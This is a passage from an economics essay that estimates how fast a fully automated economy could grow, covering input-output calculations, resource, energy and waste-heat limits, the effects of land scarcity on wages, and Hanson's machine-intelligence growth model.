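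The table gives annual growth rates as Binder adds each cost to the ones above it. In the "wartime" column, factories run day and night except during maintenance, and in the last column they never stop.

| Step | Current plant use | Wartime use | All 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
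| With construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| With saving by the Ramsey rule | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

At current plant use, the doubling time rises from 1.1 years in the top row to 3 years in the bottom row. Binder expects an automated economy to operate between the last two columns, which would mean doubling every 1.2 to 2.2 years after allowing for consumption. These rates assume that machines wear out with age rather than use. If machines wore out in proportion to use, growth with free labor would be 0.025 lower in the wartime column and 0.09 lower in the last.

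The robots and computers themselves lower growth surprisingly little, from 0.61 to 0.56. In Erdil and Besiroglu's Cobb-Douglas model, growth depended almost entirely on the price of an artificial worker, because cheap workers could replace expensive equipment. Binder rules out that substitution by fixing each industry's mix of inputs at its 2017 proportions. A steelworks therefore needs the same furnaces however cheap its workers become, and the furnaces determine how fast it can grow.

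Even so, his result is much higher than the earlier calculation with no substitution (σ = 0), which gave an A of 0.28 and growth of 0.23 per year if people reinvested everything. The difference comes mainly from which capital each calculation counts. Erdil and Besiroglu divide output by the whole economy's 70 trillion dollars of capital, but an economy that only reproduces itself needs no new homes, shops or hospitals. Dividing output of about 20 trillion dollars by Binder's 34 trillion gives an A of about 0.59, or a little over 0.5 after wear. Shifting production toward the industries that reproduce fastest raises the rate further.

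In that economy, machinery would rise from 1.1 percent of output today to 17.1 percent, construction from 4.7 to 19.5 percent, and primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent. Robot factories would account for 1.4 percent and data centers for 0.5 percent.

As a check, Binder repeated the free-labor calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser tables with 45 sectors. Sixteen have rates between 0.39 (Germany) and 0.68 (France), averaging 0.54. He sets aside Ireland (1.14) and the United Kingdom (0.92), attributing their rates to faulty data. The United States' rate is 0.54, compared with 0.61 in the detailed tables. The check shows that the result doesn't depend on anything peculiar to American industry. But it can't reveal errors in the method, since it uses the same one, and it doesn't cover China or any poor country.

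### Mines, energy and construction time

Rapid growth uses up the best deposits, and poorer ones need more equipment per ton. Among the common metals, copper is the most important example. The average copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to 0.5 percent. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock means mining roughly as much copper as has been mined so far. Binder estimates that copper mining would need 1.4 times as much capital per ton in an economy twice the present size and 3.3 times as much in one ten times the size. But iron is far more abundant, and mining is a small part of the economy. He finds that poorer metal ores would lower growth by only about 0.02 per year over the first several doublings, even if manufacturers did not try to switch materials.

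Oil is a more serious problem. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and has about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels left. Doubling the capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and expanding it to five times its present size would take far more than remains. At the growth rates in the table, an economy would reach that point in three or four years, so it would have to start replacing oil almost at once.

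Binder allows for all this in his main table by doubling the capital needed for mining and for oil and gas production, which lowers growth at wartime plant use from 0.79 to 0.70. His calculations for an all-electric economy suggest that 0.70 is too high. With the costs he projects for 2030, growth falls to 0.50 if nuclear plants supply all the power, and to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Four hours of storage won't last through a night, so a solar-only grid would need more. Growth would be 0.68 with solar power and no storage, and 0.65 with wind, but neither could supply a grid by itself.

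Construction lags lower growth here too, as they did in Erdil and Besiroglu's model. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) treats the lag as a fixed delay. In an economy with one good, if new capital takes T years to come into use and people reinvest everything, the growth rate g satisfies

g = A × e^(−gT)

where A is the growth rate without any lag. If A is 0.8, a lag of six months lowers growth to 0.59 and a lag of one year lowers it to 0.49. Longer lags also make improvements in productivity less valuable. With a one-year lag, doubling A to 1.6 raises growth only from 0.49 to 0.75.

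For the main table, Binder assumes average lags of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Because builders install some of the materials near the end, a factory's average lag is about half its construction time, so a six-month lag corresponds to a building that takes a year. Most factories now take one to two years, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. If the average lag for structures were a full year, growth at wartime use, before any allowance for mining, would be about 0.59 instead of 0.66.

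### Saving and the claim that nothing closes the gap

Saving changes the result more than any physical constraint in the study. Every row of the main table except the last assumes that people reinvest all output beyond what is needed to replace worn-out capital. The last row applies the Ramsey rule, and its figures match an η of 1.5 and a rate of impatience of 0.10 per year. At current plant use, that means reinvesting about half of net output. The share of net output reinvested today is far lower, because most investment only replaces worn-out capital. An economy that reinvested a fifth of its net output would grow at about 0.09 per year, doubling in a little under eight years.

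Binder argues that competition would keep reinvestment high. Suppose two countries start with equal output and can each grow at 0.80 per year by reinvesting everything. If one does so and the other reinvests half, the first will have more than twice the output of the second after two years. This is a plausible reason for competing governments and companies to save heavily, but it is less persuasive for households or for countries that trust their neighbors.

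Binder thinks economists who forecast that AI will add a few percentage points to growth are implicitly forecasting that full automation won't happen. He claims that no combination of resource constraints and construction lags can close the gap between those forecasts and his. His figures mostly support this. If we start from the solar economy with batteries at wartime plant use, and apply lags and saving in the same proportions as in his table, growth is still about 0.21 per year and output doubles in less than four years. Low saving could close much more of the gap than resource constraints or construction lags.

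### Fixed recipes, average plants and changing prices

Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was within a couple of percentage points. That is good evidence for the method over five years in an economy with familiar industries. Binder's calculation applies the method to a much larger change, because the fastest-growing economy has about 16 times today's share of machinery.

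The recipes come from a time when labor was expensive, and keeping them fixed probably makes the estimate too low. In Part 3, Binder lets them change without any new technology. Removing offices, driver's cabs, personnel departments and other costs of employing people raises growth at wartime use from 0.68 to 0.88 per year, after lags but before any allowance for mining. He is more confident of this than of his other changes, which include cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and a shift from machinery toward robot labor. Together, the changes put the rate between 1 and 2 per year. The evidence for the upper part of that range is weak. The limits on how cheaply engineers could build each kind of equipment are estimates by the AI model Claude, not based on measurements, and the estimated shift toward labor is extrapolated from small wage changes to a collapse in the cost of labor.

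Part 3 also reports that the free-labor growth rate calculated from US tables has more than halved since 1947. Over those seventy years, industry replaced workers with machines, which raised both output per worker and the amount of capital used per unit of output. This made sense when workers were scarce, but it reduced how fast the economy could reproduce its capital. A robot economy might therefore go back to some older methods.

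Tables of this kind also describe the average existing plant, but the next dam or port may have to use a worse site than the existing ones. The calculation accounts for this only in mining. However, Binder notes that a manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile of productivity produces about 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs. He thinks AI management could close about a third of that gap, but that this would have only a modest effect on growth.

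The capital data may lead to an overestimate of the free-labor rate. Binder uses the current value of existing equipment and buildings after depreciation. He acknowledges that much of measured depreciation reflects obsolescence, which means a machine has lost value because better ones exist. It may still produce as much as ever, and a second one like it would cost the full price. If new capital cost 50% more per unit of output than the tables imply, the free-labor rate at current plant use would fall from 0.61 to about 0.4. Slower physical wear would offset a little of that drop.

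The tables are in dollars, and full automation would change relative prices enormously. These changes wouldn't affect the calculated growth rate if each row covered a single good with a fixed recipe. In the two-sector example, 100 machines become 140 whatever a machine costs. But a real row such as machinery combines many products, and a fast-growing economy would buy a different mix of them. Prices matter much more for GDP. Binder measures physical output and doesn't convert it to GDP, because machine-made goods would become so cheap that GDP could be misleading. His growth rates are therefore not forecasts of GDP, which could grow more slowly if spending shifts toward human services.

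The costs of robots and computing are assumptions about machines that don't exist yet. If both were ten times higher, growth at current plant use would be 0.33 instead of 0.56, before accounting for mining, lags and consumption. Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing power extends about a hundred times above his central estimate. At the top of that range, the computing for one worker would require about 330,000 dollars of capital, nearly as much as all the capital an American worker uses now, and it would no longer be true that labor costs hardly matter.

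### How long the economy would take to change shape

Today's economy has far too few machine-tool factories and steelworks to grow at its von Neumann rate, just as the two-sector economy with 100 tons had too few materials. Binder studies the change in Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), beginning with a simple formula. Investors put a fraction i of GDP each year into a separate automated sector, which reinvests everything and grows at rate g. If v is the ratio of capital to annual output, the new sector matches the old economy after

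ln(1 + g × v/i) / g years

With g at 0.45, v at 3 and i at 0.13, roughly the share of US GDP that now goes into physical capital, total output doubles in 5.4 years. If investors put in 130 times less, or 0.1 percent of GDP, doubling still takes only 16 years, because the automated sector supplies most of its own growth.

Binder then models the transition with 71 sectors, without letting consumption fall below its present level. Machinery and metals production double within months, because so little of either exists now. Energy grows most slowly, because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of capital, so he uses its output as a measure of the whole economy.

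| Years until energy output reaches | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current plant use | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Wartime plant use | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

These figures include the cost of robots and computing but assume that new capital is ready at once and that people invest everything beyond today's consumption. If new capital instead takes half a year to be ready and people invest half of output, the first doubling at wartime rates of use takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Investing more than about 70 percent of output doesn't help, because the machinery and construction industries can't expand any faster. Tearing down existing buildings and equipment for parts would save no more than a few months, because most of that capital still serves consumers and houses are of little use for building factories.

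Binder's estimate that energy output would double in four to five years assumes that nearly all plants run day and night from the start. At current rates of plant use, the first doubling takes more than four years even without lags. He also assumes a central planner with perfect foresight and an automated economy that works well from the first day, though he acknowledges that investors and builders would need time to learn. In practice, investors would have to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first. The model has only 71 sectors, so it could miss a shortage of one essential product, such as advanced chips or large transformers, within a broader category. However, industry may already have expanded production of robots, chips and power by the time full automation is possible, which would shorten the transition.

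## Land and other inputs that cannot be multiplied

Self-copying machines can produce more robots, furnaces and power stations, but not more land. When production needs a fixed input such as land, doubling the capital stock less than doubles output, and the growth rate of an AK economy falls as the economy expands. How fast it falls depends on the share of income that goes to landowners and on how easily capital can replace land.

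### Growth with a small, constant land share

Suppose machines do all the work, technology is constant, and landowners receive a fraction γ of income however much capital there is. Their share stays constant when the elasticity of substitution (σ) between land and capital is exactly one. Counting the economy's land as 1 unit, the production function is

Y = A × K^(1−γ)

Starting capital also counts as 1 unit, so A is output per unit of capital at the start. Putting this function into the accumulation equation and dividing by K gives capital's growth rate:

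g = sA × K^(−γ) − δ

The first term is the gross rate, which is growth before depreciation. It was constant in the AK economy, but here each doubling of capital multiplies it by 2^(−γ). If γ is 0.05, the gross rate falls by 3.4 percent per doubling. It halves only after 1/γ = 20 doublings, when the economy has about a million times its original capital.

Without depreciation, K^γ rises by the same amount, γsA, every year. Capital after t years is therefore

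K = (1 + γsA × t)^(1/γ)

This is a power law, which eventually falls behind every exponential curve but never levels off. The table compares it with an AK economy that has the same starting gross rate of 0.30 per year.

| Year | Gross rate with land (γ = 0.05) | Capital with land | Capital in the AK economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 16 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.23 | 190 | 403 |
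| 40 | 0.19 | 12,000 | 163,000 |
| 67 | 0.15 | 1 million | 536 million |

With depreciation, growth stops once the gross rate has fallen to δ, which happens when capital reaches (sA/δ)^(1/γ). If A is 1.5, the saving rate is 0.2 and δ is 0.05, the gross rate starts at six times depreciation and growth lasts for 52 doublings of capital. If A is one third and the other values are the same, the gross rate starts a third above depreciation and growth stops after about 8 doublings, before the gross rate has halved.

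A fixed saving rate makes growth stop sooner than it might otherwise. Under the Ramsey rule, households add capital until its return after depreciation falls to their rate of impatience, θ. With θ at 0.02 and A at one third, that takes 44 doublings, compared with 8 under the fixed saving rate. By then, households would be investing 68 percent of output just to replace worn-out machines, so the actual number of doublings could easily be lower.

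### When land is hard to replace

A constant land share is a generous assumption because it implies that enough machinery can produce any amount of output from one field. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between land and capital is below one, output has a ceiling, as it did when capital accumulated around a fixed number of workers.

Let σ be 0.5 and let land receive 5 percent of income at the start. If capital grows m times larger, output compared with its starting level is

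Y = 1 / (0.95/m + 0.05)

As m grows, the first term in the denominator shrinks toward zero and output approaches 1/0.05, or 20 times its initial level. The last column of the table shows the wage of a person whose job a machine can do, assuming the machine always costs the same to build.

| Capital | Output | Land's share of income | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 10% | 0.91 |
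| 10 | 6.9 | 34% | 0.48 |
| 19 | 10.0 | 50% | 0.28 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 84% | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 98% | 0.0004 |

Nearly all income eventually goes to land rent. Rent per acre rises with the square of output, so it reaches 100 times its starting level when output has grown tenfold, and it approaches a limit of 400 times that level.

The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. With the same starting share, output can grow at most 3.6-fold if σ is 0.3, but 160,000-fold if σ is 0.8. The ceiling also depends on the starting share. At σ = 0.5, a share of 10 percent halves the ceiling to 10-fold, and a share of 1 percent raises it to 100-fold.

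### Why wages fall

On a 100-acre farm with ten workers, each worker has ten acres. If the owner adds 90 robots that do the same work, each worker, human or robot, has one acre, and another worker adds much less to the harvest than before. The owner can buy more tractors for the enlarged workforce, but not more land.

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz modeled an economy of this kind in 2019. In the summary by Trammell and Korinek, investors divide capital between equipment and robots that replace workers perfectly. Land is plentiful at first, so its owners receive little. Equipment and robots grow at the same rate, and the wage stays constant, as in the earlier models without land. But capital is a poor substitute for land, so land eventually becomes scarce. Land's share of income then approaches 100 percent and the wage falls toward zero. Trammell and Korinek note that the same thing happens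 in any model where production also needs a fixed input that is hard to replace.

Their comparison of robots with immigrants breaks down here, because investors can build equipment for the newcomers but can't add land.

Korinek and Suh find that wages can fall to the rent on a machine even when people keep some tasks forever. They add to their task model a fixed input, which they call minerals or matter, that receives a constant share of income. Capital then stops accumulating at some maximum while automation continues, and eventually there are more people than the remaining work needs. In a simulation where the fixed input receives 10 percent of income, wages peak after about 10 years and labor stops being scarce after 25. The result depends heavily on the assumption that technology is constant apart from automation.

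The wage stops falling before it reaches zero if people stop investing when the return gets too low. In Korinek and Suh's model, the rent on a unit of capital settles at the rate of impatience plus depreciation. With the values used here, that is 0.07 per year, so an artificial worker that costs 15,000 dollars to build would rent for 1,050 dollars a year. A person doing the same work could earn no more than that, down from a little over 20,000 dollars when such machines first came into use.

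Workers can also lose as consumers. Even if wages kept pace with the price of machine-made goods, workers would have to bid for living space against landowners and owners of capital. Landowners gain from the scarcity of land. In principle, a government could tax land rent and distribute the proceeds without reducing the amount of land.

Whether cheaper goods push up land rents depends on how people respond to the lower prices. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song 2026) models an economy with an automated good and a good in fixed supply. In this model, automation raises rent on the fixed good only if total spending on the automated good falls. For example, if the automated good's price halves and people buy 50 percent more of it, they spend a quarter less on it and have more left to bid for land. If they buy three times as much, they spend more on it and land rent falls. The results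 are theoretical, the numbers come from simulations, and the model leaves out capital accumulation. But the condition resembles the one in the growth model, where land rent takes a larger share only when other things are poor substitutes for land.

### The objection that the exponent must be exactly one

Growth at a constant rate requires the exponent on capital to be exactly one. Samuel Hammond, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), calls this a "knife edge" condition. If the exponent is even slightly lower, diminishing returns eventually make long-run growth depend on technology again, as in Solow's model. If it is slightly higher, growth becomes hyperbolic. Hammond concludes that forecasts of explosive growth follow trivially from the exponent modelers choose, and that economists usually treat the AK economy as a toy model.

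He is right about the infinite future. At constant technology, an exponent of 0.99 rules out permanent exponential growth, as does an exponent of 0.5, and no measurement could establish that the exponent is exactly one. But forecasts of fast growth over a few decades only require that output can grow enough before growth stops. The table shows how many times output can double before then under different assumptions, at a saving rate of 0.2. The first two columns of results include depreciation of 0.05 per year.

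| Land's starting share and σ | A = one third | A = 1.5 | A = 1.5, no depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, σ = 1 | 7.9 | 49 | no limit |
| 10%, σ = 1 | 3.7 | 23 | no limit |
| 5%, σ = 0.8 | 4.9 | 12 | 17 |
| 5%, σ = 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| 5%, σ = 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

An exponent of 0.95 instead of 1 matters much less than Hammond suggests when machines are productive. If their productivity, A, is 1.5, output could double 49 times before growth stopped, far more than any physical economy could manage on one planet. The objection is stronger if A stays at one third, because production then barely outpaces depreciation even at the start. It is strongest if land is hard to replace with other inputs, but in that case growth is limited by the low elasticity of substitution, which a debate about exponents leaves out.

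Output can grow rapidly for a while even when it has a hard ceiling. In the case with σ at 0.5 and A at 1.5, output grows at 0.24 per year at first and reaches ten times its starting level after about 16 years. By then growth has slowed to 0.05 per year and half of all income goes to landowners. Hammond likewise expects AI to produce a temporary speed-up that could be quite dramatic, though he struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30 percent a year.

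He also points to Qatar, where he argues that migrant workers are so plentiful that one more adds very little. Qatar is a fair example of diminishing returns to labor, but it is weaker evidence about an economy that multiplies its buildings and equipment along with its workers.

### How large the fixed share is

Land's measured share of income differs greatly between industries. In *Measuring Factor Income Shares at the Sector Level*, Valentinyi and Herrendorf (2008) divided capital's income in the United States between land, structures and equipment. Agriculture had by far the largest land share, which mostly explains why its total capital share was more than twice that of construction. In an earlier draft covering five sectors, they found sizeable land shares in agriculture and services but small ones in the rest.

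This pattern is encouraging for growth led by machines. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, construction, machinery and metals make up a far larger share of output than they do now, while farming and most services serve consumers and could grow more slowly. The value of γ that matters for reproducing capital is therefore probably lower than the economy-wide land share. But an economy that makes many more machines spends more of its income on metals, so the present share of minerals may understate their importance. Korinek and Suh's 10 percent for all fixed inputs doesn't resolve this, because it is an assumption chosen for illustration.

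A small share today is also weak evidence that an input will stay unimportant. At σ = 0.5, land's share rises from 5 to 34 percent as capital grows tenfold. Some fixed inputs have no income share at all because they have no owner and no price. The atmosphere's ability to get rid of heat is one example, yet it would limit a large enough economy.

Housing offers some evidence on substitution. Rognlie (2016) studied why capital's share of income, after depreciation, had been rising in large developed economies. Part of his explanation is that land became scarcer and homes became more expensive to build. This reduced the quantity of housing, but rents per unit rose more than enough to offset the reduction, so housing's share of income went up. An input whose share rises as it becomes scarcer has a σ below one. Rognlie calls the explanation incomplete. Housing is also a consumer good, and people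 may find it harder to live with less space than firms would find it to stack robots in taller factories. His evidence is a good reason to doubt that land's share will stay constant, but it doesn't give a value of σ for an automated industrial economy.

### Truly fixed inputs and slow ones

Korinek and Suh count land, space, minerals and solar radiation as fixed, and computers, robots, factories and power plants as reproducible. Chips and the equipment that makes them may well be bottlenecks for some years, but investment can produce more of both, so these shortages delay growth without setting a ceiling on it.

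The economy could use much more of several inputs on the fixed list than it does now. Industry can spread over more of the Earth's surface, and miners can extract more copper by spending more capital per ton. Binder found that this extra spending would slow growth only slightly over the first several doublings. Such inputs behave at first like costly reproducible inputs and only later like fixed ones. A plot in the center of a large city is fixed in a stricter sense, because its value comes from its position, but a robot factory doesn't need to be there.

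Erdil and Besiroglu accept that some resource must eventually stop growth, but they ask whether one will do so before growth reaches 30 percent a year. They start with history. Growth has sped up about 30-fold since the agricultural era, and they count one new bottleneck in that time, the speed at which the human population can grow. A simple statistical rule applied to this record gives a 40 percent chance that another bottleneck appears before growth speeds up another tenfold. One past bottleneck is very little evidence, and after looking at particular inputs they consider the figure too high.

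They note that towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land, which leaves room for a 67-fold expansion, or six doublings. An economy that grew 30 percent a year and needed land in proportion to its output would use all of it in 16 years. The calculation counts farms and forests as available, so the practical limit would come sooner unless factories used land more intensively. They conclude that fixed inputs are unlikely to prevent explosive growth, although the fast growth might not last long. That conclusion seems reasonable given their numbers, but it also relies partly on better technology, which they estimate could sustain explosive growth even with a capital exponent as low as 0.68.

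Energy use has more room to grow than Erdil and Besiroglu suggest. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put world energy use at 633 exajoules a year and the sunlight reaching the Earth at about 5.47 million. Energy use would have to grow about 8,600-fold, or double 13 times, to equal that sunlight. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures give a ratio of only about 1,100, because their estimate of energy use is roughly twice as high and their estimate of sunlight is about a quarter as large.

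Heat would become a problem before an economy used all that sunlight. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth must radiate into space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate that this waste heat now averages 0.04 watts per square meter of the Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases people have added contribute 2.7 watts, so waste heat would catch up with them after about six doublings of energy use. With present values for sunlight and for the share of it that the Earth reflects, their formula for the warming in degrees Celsius becomes

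warming = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

where Q is waste heat in watts per square meter. Balbi and Lingam consider two thresholds. Rapid warming of about 6 degrees might be enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity. Warming of about 42 degrees could start the planet losing its water to space. The formula gives 6 degrees when Q is about 20, which is nine doublings of today's energy use, and 42 degrees when Q is about 172, which is twelve. They regard the formula as an underestimate of the warming, because it leaves out other changes to the climate.

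Solar power heats the planet less than nuclear or fossil energy, since much of the sunlight that panels absorb would have warmed the ground anyway. The extra heat comes from light that the Earth would otherwise have reflected. At best, solar power's warming effect is 30 percent of the energy used, which postpones the 6-degree threshold by a little under two doublings. Moving industry into space would avoid the limit. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, the Sun's entire output would allow 44 doublings.

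If technology stays constant, energy use doubles whenever output does. An economy growing at 2 percent a year would take about 310 years to double nine times. The AK economy with artificial workers costing 15,000 dollars each grows at 0.25 per year and would take 25 years.

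## Technological progress at a steady rate

With constant technology, an automated economy grows at a constant rate at best, and it slows if land runs short. Steady technological progress changes both results, even at today's modest pace. The simplest way to include this progress is to let the productivity of capital, A, grow at a constant rate g for reasons outside the model.

### An AK economy with improving machines

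Output in an AK economy is A × K, so its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of A and K. A grows at g and capital grows at sA − δ, which gives

growth rate of output = g + sA − δ

Aghion and colleagues use this economy as their first example of a Type I explosion. Better machines immediately produce more output, which adds g to the growth rate. Some of the extra output goes into building more machines, which raises sA. Since sA grows at rate g, the economy's growth rate eventually rises exponentially.

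The acceleration can be slow. If A rises by 2 percent a year, sA takes about 35 years to double. With A starting at one third, a saving rate of 0.2 and depreciation of 0.05, output grows at 0.037 per year at first, 0.05 after ten years, 0.10 after 35 and 0.24 after 70. If A instead doubles every two years, growth starts at 0.36 per year and reaches 2.4 after ten years, when output is about 7,500 times its starting level.

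Computing power per dollar may double that fast, but A covers all capital, including furnaces and trucks. In Erdil and Besiroglu's production function, halving the cost of artificial workers every two years raises A by only about 0.24 per year. The growth equation also assumes that progress improves machines already in use. If progress improves only new machines, the separate g drops out of the equation, but sA still doubles in the same amount of time.

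People could save less as returns rise, but Trammell and Korinek show that this can't stop growth from accelerating as long as η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, stays constant. Under the Ramsey rule with η at 2, the example economy's consumption growth rises from 0.13 to about 0.30 per year when A doubles from one third to two thirds.

### Why output stays finite at every date

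If Y₀ and A₀ are the starting values of output and A, output after t years is

Y = Y₀ × exp[(g − δ) × t + (sA₀/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)]

This is an exponential inside an exponential. It grows extremely fast, but it gives a finite number for every t. In the simplest hyperbolic economy, the growth rate is a constant k times output, and the solution is

Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀ × t)

The denominator reaches zero after 1/(kY₀) years, and output becomes infinite.

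In the AK economy with 2 percent progress, sA doubles every 35 years, however large the economy is, so output doubles more often in each 35-year period than in the one before. In the hyperbolic economy, the growth rate doubles whenever output does, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. Having twice the capital with the same technology would not change the growth rate in the AK economy, but would double it in the hyperbolic economy. Hyperbolic growth therefore requires some way for a larger economy to speed up progress, such as research.

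The word "singularity" is used both for infinite output at a finite date and for a change to accelerating growth. Aghion and colleagues note that Vernor Vinge appears to have meant the first, while Ray Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 seems to describe only the second. Nordhaus's threshold of 20 percent a year fits either meaning. Growth accelerates in his own simulation, and Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that the rate of innovation in it never changes.

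### Steady growth with land

Now suppose that land receives a constant share γ of income, so that Y = A × K^(1−γ), and that A still grows at g. If people invest a constant share of output, capital and output eventually grow at the same rate. That rate must satisfy

growth = g + (1 − γ) × growth

so growth = g/γ. With progress of 1 percent a year and a land share of 5 percent, the economy settles at 0.20 per year, or about 20 percent. If it grew faster, capital would outrun output, each machine would yield less, and growth would slow. If progress improves only capital, and not the use of land, the production function is (AK)^(1−γ) and the rate is g(1 − γ)/γ, or 0.19.

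A fixed input therefore turns endless acceleration into fast exponential growth. The growth rate is 0.10 if land's share is 10 percent and 0.50 if it is 2 percent. It rises without limit as the share approaches zero, because the economy becomes an AK economy again. Trammell and Korinek put the present share of natural resources below 5 percent and regard the loss of endless acceleration as a technicality when the share is that small.

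However, the economy can take a very long time to reach the steady rate. With A starting at one third, a saving rate of 0.2 and depreciation of 0.05, capital grows at 0.017 per year at first. Its growth rate takes about 80 years to reach 0.075 and about 190 years to reach 0.15, when the capital stock is 13 million times its original size. If A starts at 1.5, output grows at 0.25 per year at first and is still growing at above 0.20 a century later. For the first few decades, growth depends much more on how productive the machines are when they replace labor than on g/γ.

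The result also requires an elasticity of substitution (σ) between land and capital of exactly one. If σ is below one and progress is general, growth eventually falls to g, which is 1 percent a year in this example. If σ is below one and progress improves only machines, output cannot rise above a fixed limit.

Trammell and Korinek find that even when σ is one, general technological progress leaves wages constant in the long run for people whom machines can fully replace. If only machines improve, those wages fall.

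### Hanson's economy of people and machines

The economist Robin Hanson (2001), in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, worked out a full example with human workers, machine workers and steady progress. With his parameter values, the production function is

Y = A × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02

Here A is general technology and M is ordinary computers, which help people work. K is all other capital, including education. L is human workers plus any machines intelligent enough to replace them. The exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input less than doubles output. The remaining 0.23 acts like the share of a fixed input, which is called land in Trammell and Korinek's simplified version of the model.

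Hanson assumes that general technology improves by 1 percent a year, that the human population grows by 1.5 percent, and that computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of 0.347 per year. Other capital grows as fast as output. Computers grow faster by 0.347, because the same spending buys more of them each year. Before machines replace workers, growth satisfies

growth = 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.5 × growth + 0.02 × (growth + 0.347)

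which gives 0.043 per year, or a doubling every 16 years. Once investors also build machine workers, L grows as fast as the stock of computers, and the equation becomes

growth = 0.01 + 0.5 × growth + 0.27 × (growth + 0.347)

The solution is 0.45 per year, and output doubles every 18 months. The number of machine workers grows even faster, at 0.80 per year.

The saving rate doesn't appear in either equation. An economy that saves less ends up with less capital relative to output but eventually grows at the same rate. If households follow the Ramsey rule with a rate of impatience of 0.02, growth of 0.45 requires investing about three-quarters of output when η is 1 and two-fifths when η is 2. Hanson also leaves out depreciation and construction time, which would delay the change but not alter the final rate in his model.

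Some jobs might always go to people, perhaps because customers value being served by a human. If those jobs keep an exponent of 0.05, Hanson finds that output doubles every 27 months instead of 18, and wages rise with output per person.

In another version, computers take over one type of job after another. In one example, their share of job types rises from a quarter to three-quarters in four years, assuming that output per person is already growing by 22 percent a year. At 2.8 percent, the model economy's growth rate before the change, the same shift would take about six years.

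### The price at which machines replace workers

Investors build machine workers once a worker's wage covers the yearly cost of owning one. In Hanson's model, that cost is

(interest rate + rate at which computer prices fall) × price of the machine

A machine's owner gives up interest on the purchase price and also loses money as newer machines get cheaper. With interest at 5 percent and prices halving every two years, owning a machine costs about 40 percent of its price per year. For work that pays $78,000 a year, the marginal product of labor in the 2019 US economy, investors would start building machines when the price fell to about $197,000. If prices were constant, investors would have no reason to wait for cheaper machines and would pay up to $1.56 million.

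Wages rise with output per person until capital fully replaces labor. After that, the wage equals the yearly cost of a machine, so it falls with computer prices, halving every two years once the interest rate has settled. People can still become richer if they own a constant share of the capital.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that a brain's worth of computing cost about $15,000 in 2023, far below $197,000. If hardware were all that an artificial worker needed, investors would already have replaced most workers. The missing parts are software that can do whole jobs and, for physical work, affordable robot bodies.

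Hanson's paper cites his own projection from historical growth, whose median forecast was that the world economy would begin doubling every one or two years around 2025. He noted large uncertainty, and the change had not happened by late 2026. The hardware arrived roughly on schedule, so its price alone did not predict the date well.

### How much depends on cheaper computers

The table repeats Hanson's calculation with different rates of decline in computer prices and his other values unchanged.

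| Computer prices halve every | Growth before machines replace workers | Growth afterwards | Doubling time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.058 | 0.86 | 10 months |
| 2 years | 0.043 | 0.45 | 18 months |
| 3 years | 0.038 | 0.31 | 2.2 years |
| 5 years | 0.034 | 0.21 | 3.4 years |
| 10 years | 0.032 | 0.12 | 5.6 years |
| Never | 0.029 | 0.043 | 16 years |

About nine-tenths of the 45 percent comes from falling computer prices. If computer prices stay constant, replacing workers raises growth only from 2.9 to 4.3 percent a year.

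That modest result also reflects the large fixed share of 0.23. If the share were 0.05, growth would be 0.20 per year even with constant computer prices, as in the economy with land. To show how sensitive his model is, Hanson raises all the exponents by a fifth and lowers general progress so that growth before the change stays about the same. The fixed share drops to 0.076, and output then doubles in less than six months. He calls his main estimate conservative, partly because growth theorists often assume constant returns to scale and partly because progress in his model doesn't speed up as the economy grows.

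A less secure assumption is that the whole cost of a machine worker falls as fast as the price of computer hardware. If robot bodies that never get cheaper made up nearly all of the cost, growth would be only 0.074 per year. In another version of the model, Hanson separates software from hardware and lets only hardware prices fall quickly. He calls his results robust to this change. Their direction does hold, but their size is less robust, because growth drops to about 0.25 per year if software accounts for half of the machines' contribution.

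Software has improved quickly. Trammell and Korinek cite a review by Eth and Davidson, which found that the computation needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year. If this trend and recent hardware progress both continued, and bodies cost nothing, Hanson's formula would give growth of about 1.3 per year. This is a big extrapolation, because those capabilities fall well short of doing every job.

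### What computing has cost since 2001

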